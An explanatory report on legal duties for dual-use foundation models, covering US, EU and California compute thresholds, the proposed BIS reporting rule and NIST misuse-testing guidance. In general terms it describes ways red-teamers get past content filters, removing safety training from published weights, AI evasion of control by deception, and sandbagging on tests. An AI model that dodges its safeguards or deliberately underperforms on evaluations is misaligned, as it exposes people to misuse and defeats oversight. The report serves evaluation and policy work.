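# Dual-use foundation models: what their builders must report, test and document

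## What a dual-use foundation model is and what its builder may owe

A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that could also give serious help to an attacker, such as someone trying to build a weapon or break into computer systems. Export-control officials were already using the term "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and avionics, when the US government applied it to AI models in October 2023. Since then, several governments have imposed or proposed duties on the companies that train such models. Depending on the law, a company may have to report to the authorities, produce evidence that it has tested its model, or give security documentation to its customers.

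A developer trains a foundation model on a very large and mixed collection of data, and other people then put the model to many uses. The same model can summarise contracts for a law firm and debug software for a bank. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which determine the model's output for any input. Anyone with a copy of the file can run and alter the model on their own machines without asking the developer. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote a report in 2024 on models with published weights. NTIA's *Glossary* for that report notes that one model can have several sets of weights: those from the first round of training, from intermediate checkpoints, and from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

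Some developers publish their models' weights. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Either way, many people use the model through a product built by another company, called the downstream customer. Examples include a firm that builds a note-taking tool for hospitals on a model it accesses through an API, and a start-up that downloads published weights and fine-tunes them. Neither chose the original training data or observed the tests, so both depend on what the developer tells them.

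### The 2023 definition

The term comes from section 3(k) of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. The first part of the definition says that the training data must be broad and that the model "generally uses self-supervision", meaning the data supply the right answers. A training program hides the next word of a text, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the weights to make the correct word more likely next time. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, so developers can train on trillions of words.

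The next criterion is size. The model must have "at least tens of billions of parameters", the only number in the definition. Parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights. AI researchers use "foundation model" more loosely, with no minimum size, as the NTIA glossary notes. A minimum also leaves out small models that may be dangerous. NTIA's *Public Safety*, the 2024 report's chapter on the subject, gives the example of biological design tools, which help scientists design DNA sequences or new organisms. These tools were then only beginning to pass ten billion parameters, and the agency argued that sufficiently capable ones of any size should be part of the same discussion.

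The model must also be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". This excludes a chess program, however large.

The remaining element concerns danger, and it does most of the work. The model must be very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone must be able to make it so with changes that count as "easily modified". The order lists three examples:

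- **Weapons.** The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test is how much further an untrained person gets with the model than without it. Information may not be the main obstacle, since, as NTIA observed, someone still has to produce the pathogen or chemical, which takes equipment and expertise.
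- **Cyberattacks.** The model enables powerful offensive operations by automatically finding flaws in software and exploiting them, against a wide range of targets. Defenders need the first half of this ability too, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it.
- **Escape from control.** The model evades human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". This danger needs no outside attacker. In 2024 the NTIA called it "as-yet speculative", because the AI agents of the time could not carry out complex tasks independently. A year later, legislators included evasion of control among the catastrophic risks in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable models.

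The list begins with "such as", so other serious dangers can qualify. The definition is vaguer about "easily modified". It doesn't specify how much money, skill or time counts as easy, so a tester who spends a month fine-tuning a model may reach a different answer from one who spends an afternoon.

The definition's closing sentence includes models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against the dangerous use. For example, a model that could answer questions about nerve agents well is still a dual-use foundation model even if the chatbot built on it refuses every such question.

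The definition depends on what a model could do without its safeguards, because safeguards can be removed or bypassed. A developer therefore cannot take a model out of the category by adding a filter. NTIA cites 2023 work by Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a model whose weights Meta had published. This cost less than $200, and the model kept its performance. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. Users can also get around the safeguards of a model that stays on its developer's servers by "jailbreaking" it with cleverly worded requests, though the developer can still screen what they send.

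President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The nearest terms in later laws are "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU and "frontier model" in California and New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the firm Wiley, describes the New York law. According to the Congressional Research Service, a new federal order of June 2026 uses "covered frontier model" for a class of models that officials are to identify through classified tests of cyber ability.

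### Who receives the information

The duties are easiest to tell apart by who is on the receiving end.

Reports go to the government and cover either developers' activities or incidents. The 2023 order, for instance, called for information on planned training runs and on who held the weights. Under SB 53, a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", such as a theft of weights that leads to death or injury. In the EU, developers report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Much of this material is not public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which is understandable, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help the next attacker.

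Test evidence has a wider readership. The 2023 order required developers to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to the federal government. California's largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what they cut. Outside evaluators need more than a summary, because they cannot test a model without access to it. In the EU, the developers of the most capable models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and document their adversarial testing, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Officials use incident reports to learn what happened, whereas test evidence has to support a claim about what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. To judge that evidence,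 readers need to know how the developer ran the test.

EU developers must give documentation to customers who build with their models, without waiting for a request. The European Commission's list of contents consists of the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and input formats, instructions for integration, and information about the data. The list covers more than security documentation does, but it does not mention known attacks or how well the safeguards resisted them. A customer who rents a model through an API usually gets the developer's filters with it. One who downloads the weights has to replace any filter that runs on the developer's servers, and can do so only if the documentation or some other source reveals that the filter existed.

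The same fact can matter to each of these readers differently. Suppose a tester finds a phrasing that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. Customers need to know quickly so they can protect their own products. Evaluators will want to repeat the attack. Publishing the phrasing before anyone has fixed the weakness would mostly help attackers. In California, the developer may not have to report it, because a bypass that harms nobody usually falls outside the legal definition of an incident.

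### Verification and validation

When a builder says it tested a safeguard and the safeguard works, it may have checked that the safeguard meets its specification (verification) or that what was specified serves its purpose in real conditions (validation).

A content filter, for example, is a program that reads a model's answers and blocks prohibited material before it reaches the user. The developer's specification might require the filter to run on every request and to block at least 99% of a fixed set of 10,000 answers containing instructions for making certain toxins. To verify the filter, engineers run the 10,000 answers through it and search the server logs for requests that skipped it. If the filter blocks 9,940 of the answers and no request skipped it, it meets its specification.

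The filter's purpose, however, is to keep someone who wants a toxin from getting useful help. To validate the filter, red-teamers try to get that help. They might ask in a less common language, tell the model to answer in a cipher, or split the procedure into twenty innocent-looking questions and combine the replies. If they end up with a working procedure, the filter has failed, even though it still blocks 99.4% of the original set. The specification was too narrow, and rerunning the first test would not reveal that.

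Validation also depends on where the model runs. A filter that stops every attack on the developer's own service gives no protection against someone who downloads the weights and runs the model without the filter. The 2023 order seems to cover both verification and validation, though it did not use those labels. It said that testing would help ensure that AI systems "function as intended", which is close to verification, and are "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications", which is close to validation. A pass rate is weak evidence of either if it is reported without its specification.

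### Training compute and the legal thresholds

A company needs to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before spending heavily on training, but nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists. Many of the rules therefore rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe this as "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It has the advantage of combining the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

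For many large language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards from the error to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, using the full parameter count overestimates the compute.

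Training a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 10^13 tokens (ten trillion) takes about 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations. That is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but 60% of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US order and in California's law. A model of the same size would reach the American threshold at roughly 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, and an error of that size would not change which thresholds this model exceeds.

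Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines assume a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, training the model above would take about 34 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 20,000 chips.

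| Operations | Where | What the line does |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU | Suggests that a model is general-purpose, if it generates language, or images or video from text |
| 10^23 | 2023 US order | Interim reporting line for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| 10^25 | EU | Creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | 2023 US order | Interim reporting line for models of any kind |
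| 10^26 | California | Defines a "frontier model" |

The total depends on which training a developer has to count. The formula covers one round of training, and developers now usually add others. California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. If the developer of the example model used another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would become a frontier model under SB 53.

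The EU's count also includes these later stages and the computation used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The count excludes red-teaming, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a model trained with much more computation and still have a low official figure.

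The thresholds also differ in legal force. In the EU, a developer above 10^25 can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that justify the extra duties, and the European Commission can impose those duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California's definition has no such adjustment, and a foundation model counts as a frontier model only if its training compute exceeds 10^26. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below 10^26, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

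## The 2023 US order and the proposed quarterly reports

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined dual-use foundation models and required their developers to report to the government. Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin collecting information. The Commerce Department surveyed developers once, in January 2024, and in September proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any quarterly report was due.

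### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so a company could have to report before it had a model. It had to describe its current and planned training, along with the physical and cyber protections for the integrity of the training process against "sophisticated threats". An intruder who can alter the training data or code can make the model behave in ways its developer never intended.

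The company also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them and how it protected them. The owner and possessor can differ, for example when a developer stores its weights in another company's data centre.

Then came red-teaming. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidance on such tests, and developers were to report results based on it. Until the guidance existed, they had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers:

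- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation, meaning that the model copies or spreads itself

They also had to describe what they had done to reduce these dangers. Under the interim wording, they had to report the results of tests "the company has conducted" but did not have to run any. Read literally, this meant that a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results to report on this.

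Separately, any company, organisation or individual with a large computing cluster, a group of networked machines that can train models, had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This applied even if the owner never trained a model.

The Commerce Department was to decide which models and clusters had to be reported, and the order set interim thresholds until it did. The threshold for models was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences. Under the European Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours and 10^23 take about 56,000, which 1,000 chips would finish in under two and a half days. The interim rule covered "any model" above these thresholds, so a company did not have to decide first whether its model was dangerous.

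The order covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. At half its maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 23 days.

### The January 2024 survey

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the first collection of information at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Her department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. BIS later said in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, that the survey went to companies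 it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

Very little else about the survey is public. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a mid-2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, relied on the department's social media posts for the survey's date. In those posts, the department mentioned "vital information", especially safety test results. In *AI disclosures*, a freedom of information request, Holmes asked for the reports sent by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company. The request went to NIST, although BIS had run the survey, and the request's public page shows no company reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many companies answered, or how much they revealed about their tests.

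### How the quarterly reports would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the survey a pilot when it announced its proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). It published the proposed rule on September 11, 2024, and took comments for a month.

The proposed rule applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. Its definition of "company" included universities and research centres. A foreign developer with no American entity would not have had to report anything, no matter how many Americans used its model.

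A training run of more than 10^26 operations triggered a report, as did acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. The bureau raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre, which would have let a company avoid reporting by splitting them between two sites. Models trained mainly on biological sequences were to have a separate survey at the lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

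The rule counted fine-tuning as training but did not specify whether to add the stages together. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations for the first round of training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have crossed the reporting threshold only if the two stages counted as one run.

Reporting started with an email. A company with something to report would notify the bureau, which would send back questions:

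| What the company does | When |
|---|---|
| Notifies the bureau of activities in the past quarter or planned for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answers the bureau's questions | Within 30 days of receiving them |
| Corrects an incomplete filing | Within 14 days of the bureau's notice |
| Answers further questions that clarify its replies | Within 7 days, unless it obtains an extension |
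| Confirms that it has no new activity | On each of the next seven quarterly dates |

Suppose a company decides in March to start a large training run in September. Its April 15 email must include the run, because the email covers everything planned until October 15. If the bureau sends its questions on May 1, it has the answers by May 31, three months before training begins. The company does not need the bureau's approval, so it can start on schedule whatever it answered. But a company that decides in late April to start a run in June does not have to report it until July 15, after training has begun.

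The questions had to cover the three subjects listed in the order, which were training, weights and red-team results. The bureau added a fourth, other information about safety and reliability or about national security risks, and attributed it to section 4.2 as well, although the order doesn't list it. The rule also provided that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, noted that this gave the bureau very broad and flexible powers to gather information, backed by possible civil and criminal penalties.

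The rule dealt with planned activity and had no procedure for emergencies. If someone stole a model's weights on April 16, the rule did not require the developer to tell the bureau that week, though the theft might come up in a later round of questions.

The bureau promised to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the law on which it based the rule. The Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence, but this does not protect the information from hackers. At the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's March 2024 hearing, *White House Overreach on AI*, Representative Nancy Mace cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who had warned that the collected reports would give a foreign adversary a "target list" of American AI infrastructure. The bureau itself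 called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

The bureau expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The number of companies could be zero because, by the bureau's account, the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

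The developers who commented did not object to mandatory reporting itself. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers.

Others disagreed about the rule's scope. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first concern looks sound in hindsight, since Anthropic says some of the Claude models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 fell below the threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thought the rule required too little. On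 its behalf, Chaudhry (2024) proposed in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* broader reporting on red-teaming and safety practices, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of large collections of chips.

### The Defense Production Act as the legal basis

A federal agency usually needs authority from an act of Congress to issue regulations. Congress had not passed one on reporting by AI developers, so the Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law. Title I of the Act lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a manufacturer's other orders, Title III lets the government pay to expand production, and Title VII contains various other powers. The order cited only the Act as a whole, but the bureau specified section 705, in Title VII.

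Section 705 authorises the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents have delegated it to the Commerce Department, which normally uses it for one-off surveys. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry. The bureau had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

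To bring commercial AI models under this power, the bureau had to connect them to the national defence. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive with foreign rivals. The government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models, and of what kind, to decide whether to stimulate more development, which is close to what an ordinary industrial survey does.

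The bureau then extended the argument to safety. It said officials needed to see how developers trained and tested their models because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people. They also needed to know about cybersecurity because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military relied on.

The bureau's last argument was that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons. It said officials needed the results of tests for dangerous capabilities to decide whether the defence industry required new investment or better safeguards. This argument applied to a model whether or not the military would ever buy it.

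### The dispute over the Act

Critics started attacking this use of the Act soon after the order appeared. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case in testimony at the March 2024 hearing. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made three arguments:

1. The Act exists to increase defence production. Section 4.2 would produce only "reams of filings", and might discourage companies from building large models.
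2. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, and the president could not pre-empt its decision with a general reference to the Act.
3. The Act is an emergency power, and there was no emergency. American companies led the world in AI, and an "ongoing" duty implied an emergency without end.

Mace added that the new powers had "no logical sunset", because AI was not going away. The attorneys general of 20 states made a similar case in a letter to the Commerce Department. As quoted by Chilson, they also read section 4.2 as forcing companies to conduct tests, which goes further than the interim wording. Senator Mike Rounds told reporters there was "not a national emergency" on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024).

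Representative Jay Obernolte put the objection to Raimondo in June 2024, asking what AI developers had to do with defence supply chains. She replied, "It's not tanks and missiles," and said that AI, semiconductors, data centres, satellites and drones were the technology of the modern world. The exchange appears in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, a libertarian group that opposed the order, objected that Raimondo had not identified any shortage for the Act to remedy. Her reply helps to show that AI matters to defence, but it leaves open whether the government may demand safety reports from companies that do not sell to it.

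Bullock replied that the Act does not forbid continuous surveys and is not limited to increasing production. Congress has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense", which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese acquisitions of American semiconductor companies. Bullock thought critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy, but would find it much harder to show that it was illegal.

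The emergency argument is the weakest of Chilson's three, because section 705 does not require an emergency to collect information. The argument about purpose is harder to dismiss. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, so the bureau had to connect each question to one of the Act's purposes. That is easy for a question about how many companies are building large models, but a question about whether a commercial chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen qualifies only if the answer could lead to some action under the Act. This is presumably why the bureau wrote about investment in the defence industry.

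Past practice also supported the critics. LawAI considered the main legal objections "legally dubious" but acknowledged that indefinite reporting in peacetime was unusual, since past surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. In 1992, after signing a renewal of the Act, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners and workers. According to Bullock, James Baker, a former federal judge who studied the Act as a tool for governing AI, called the section 705 authority "strong" in 2021 but still predicted "challenge and controversy".

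The proposed rule proved controversial, but a court challenge looked unlikely. Bullock pointed out that a lawsuit would probably have to come from a company covered by the rule, and the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the bureau to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it put proprietary information at risk and had no end date, but the foundation trained no models and so probably could not sue.

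### After the revocation

Bullock expected the bureau to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service. The proposed rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised, based on a copy collected in November 2024. The January 2024 survey is the only collection under section 4.2 that the bureau has described publicly.

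The revocation left section 705 in place, and the argument about the Act returned in 2026 with some of the sides reversed. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, thought in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which lets the government compel a company to accept contracts. He called this power far more coercive than the reporting that Republicans had condemned as overreach. He added that Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law did not cover AI at all.

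In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted that the Defense Production Act allowed the president to force developers to submit their models for government vetting. They read Title VII of the Act as a set of administrative aids, useful for finding weak points in supply chains. Handing over a model is a bigger demand than answering questions about one, so their doubts do not settle whether quarterly reports would have been lawful.

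Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump has nevertheless cited the Act as one of the existing laws that could rein in AI threats. Phillips reported in September that the Act was due to expire in December 2026.

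## US guidance on testing for misuse and on secure development

The 2023 order also asked NIST for guidance, and two of the resulting documents deal specifically with dual-use foundation models. NIST AI 800-1 explains how a developer can foresee, test for and limit deliberate misuse of its model. NIST SP 800-218A covers secure development, including how to protect training data and weights from theft and tampering. Neither document binds a company by itself. NIST finalized SP 800-218A in July 2024, but had only released a second draft of AI 800-1 five days before President Trump revoked the order.

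### The seven objectives of AI 800-1

The second draft is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The institute, then part of NIST, wrote it mainly for the companies that train models. It covers weapons and cyberattacks as well as harms that already happen, such as AI-generated sexual images of children. It does not cover accidents. The draft has seven objectives, each with suggested practices. For each practice, it gives examples of records that could show whether the developer followed it and how well it worked.

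The work begins before training, when the developer forecasts what its model will be able to do by looking at "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. The developer then draws up threat profiles, each of which identifies an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm that would follow. A criminal gang and a government that both want to automate the search for software flaws get separate profiles, because they might use the results differently. For chemical and biological weapons, the draft suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, a single trained scientist, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

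For each threat profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It counts only the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. For this first objective, the developer should produce a list of proxy models, the threat profiles with an argument that they cover enough of the possible threats, and a risk assessment for each profile. Where possible, it should also compare its past forecasts with what later happened. This comparison may be the most useful record, since it is the only one that shows whether the developer's forecasts are accurate.

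The second objective is a plan that matches each dangerous ability with safeguards. A developer might filter biological sequence data out of the training set, train the model to refuse certain requests, or restrict who can use it. The developer should record how it chose the safeguards, why it considers them adequate, and what it will do if later tests show they are not. If no practical safeguard is sufficient, the institute suggests delaying development may be appropriate.

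Third, the developer protects the model from theft, "if necessary", according to the heading. The draft mentions insiders as well as hackers, and suggests requiring two people to act together to access the weights. A company whose safety case depends on keeping the weights secret should develop the model only once it has made theft sufficiently unlikely. The developer records a summary of its security measures and the evidence about them, including any penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in.

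The fourth objective is to measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The developer should keep the list of test tasks, the results, a sample of the data and a description of the method detailed enough for someone else to repeat it. It should also explain how the tasks relate to the threat profiles. For a red-team exercise, the record includes the team's goal, expertise, resources, time and level of access. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a failed attempt came from six specialists working for two months or one contractor working for an afternoon.

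To decide whether to release the model, the developer estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and leaves a "margin of safety", because attackers will keep learning after release. The margin should be larger for harms that are more severe or less certain. The developer can offer the model through an API first and publish the weights later, if at all. It should record the level of access each release gives, the risks it found, and why it concluded that it had managed them adequately.

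The sixth objective is monitoring after release. An automated system can scan all traffic cheaply and pass suspicious cases to human reviewers, which also limits how many private conversations people read. The institute recommends incident drills, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and a "safe harbor" policy, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test the model in good faith. Most of the records for this objective are policies and summaries of procedures.

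The last objective of AI 800-1 is disclosure. Developers should publish regular transparency reports with their test methods and results, and tell downstream companies what they need to do to manage misuse. EU law requires the developers of the most capable models to write a comparable model report. Under AI 800-1, developers should also share verified reports of misuse with incident databases and other developers, but each developer chooses which incidents to report.

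The draft doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. It refers to "the organization's risk tolerances", so two companies with identical test results could follow all seven objectives and make opposite decisions. It encourages outside audits but doesn't assign anyone to check the records; licensed verifiers appear only in later federal bills. The guidance can make a company's reasoning available to anyone the company allows to see it.

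### What test evidence can show

Capability tests are the cheapest source of evidence of misuse risk. In the simplest tests, a program asks the model multiple-choice questions and scores the answers. More realistic tests give the model tools and a computer. In a "capture the flag" challenge, for example, the model has to break into a test server and retrieve hidden text. In the most expensive tests, a person follows the model's instructions in a real laboratory.

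An inexpensive test is most informative when the model fails it. For example, a model that cannot find a security flaw in ten lines of code is unlikely to find one in a large commercial program. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can answer questions about virology without being able to help anyone grow a virus. The institute therefore suggests starting with inexpensive tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear.

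NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 publication on benchmark statistics announced in NIST's *New Report*, warns against confusing a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions with its accuracy on all the similar questions that someone could have asked. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions is 80%, but as an estimate of its accuracy on all similar questions, that figure has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Running the same 200 questions ten times reduces the error from random variation in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions.

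Benchmark results are also a poor guide to how consistently an AI agent performs. Princeton researchers wrote to NIST about agent reliability in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A business may have no use for an agent that completes a task once in ten attempts, but an attacker who can retry without being caught may need only one success.

Human uplift studies measure the marginal risk more directly. Researchers give one group of people the model and a comparison group only the tools they would otherwise have, then compare how many in each group complete the task. The institute considers this the only way to get a directly meaningful result when a task doesn't divide neatly into a human part and an AI part. For safety, researchers can replace a dangerous biological agent with a harmless one that has similar properties.

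These studies need many participants. Suppose 20 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model and 20 without one. Nine succeed with the model and four without it, or 45% versus 20%. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about −3 to +53 percentage points, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all. A developer could correctly report "no statistically significant uplift", but that would not be evidence of safety.

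Safeguard red-teaming tests whether an attacker can get at abilities the model already has. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that test AI, leaves it out of its best practices for benchmark evaluations. Under AI 800-1, the red team should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker could, and should have comparable expertise, time and money. If it has less, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or dividing a hard task into easier pieces. The developer should also waive any terms of service that would prohibit the testing.

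The tests that matter depend on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, so good results from safeguard tests provide little assurance. The main question is then what the model can do without safeguards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, has evaluated several such models. NIST lists an April 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro and an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

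### How much 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get a prohibited answer out of a model, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is therefore about 1%. A common shortcut for estimating it is to divide three by the number of attempts. The true success rate could be zero, but a rate just under 1% would still produce no successes more than 5% of the time.

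An attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows how this chance changes with the size of the test.

| Attempts in the test, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
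| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To bring the last figure down to 5%, the red team would need about 5,840 failed attempts and no successes. Automated attacks can easily reach that number, but skilled human testers, who are better at inventing new approaches, are much slower. A developer that runs its own service can also ban users after a few suspicious requests, which makes it harder for an attacker to get 100 tries.

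The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble a real attacker's, but neither is likely. If the red team wrote ten basic attacks and made 30 variations of each, it may have learned little more than that ten ideas fail. Real attackers study each refusal, change their approach and combine the parts that worked, so their later attempts are better than their first. The institute calls safeguards "often brittle", and once one attacker finds a wording that works reliably, anyone who copies it will have a success rate close to 100%, whatever the average was in the test.

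Capability tests can also underestimate a model. A model that fails a task when asked plainly might succeed with better instructions, software tools or some fine-tuning. AI 800-1 tells developers to use all of these to get the best performance they can, and to allow for attackers who have more resources than the testers. The problem is harder when a model recognises a test and deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the result if the model holds back every time. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks may bring out the hidden ability, though a developer can't be sure that it has.

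Testing is still useful, because one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail and one completed task proves that the model can do it. A test that finds no problem is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how hard the testers tried. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) treats evaluation before release as one of five safeguard practices, alongside data filtering, later training, monitoring and access control. A company that combines them does not have to rely only on the red team's failed attacks to argue that its model is safe.

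### Criticism of the first draft and NIST's answers

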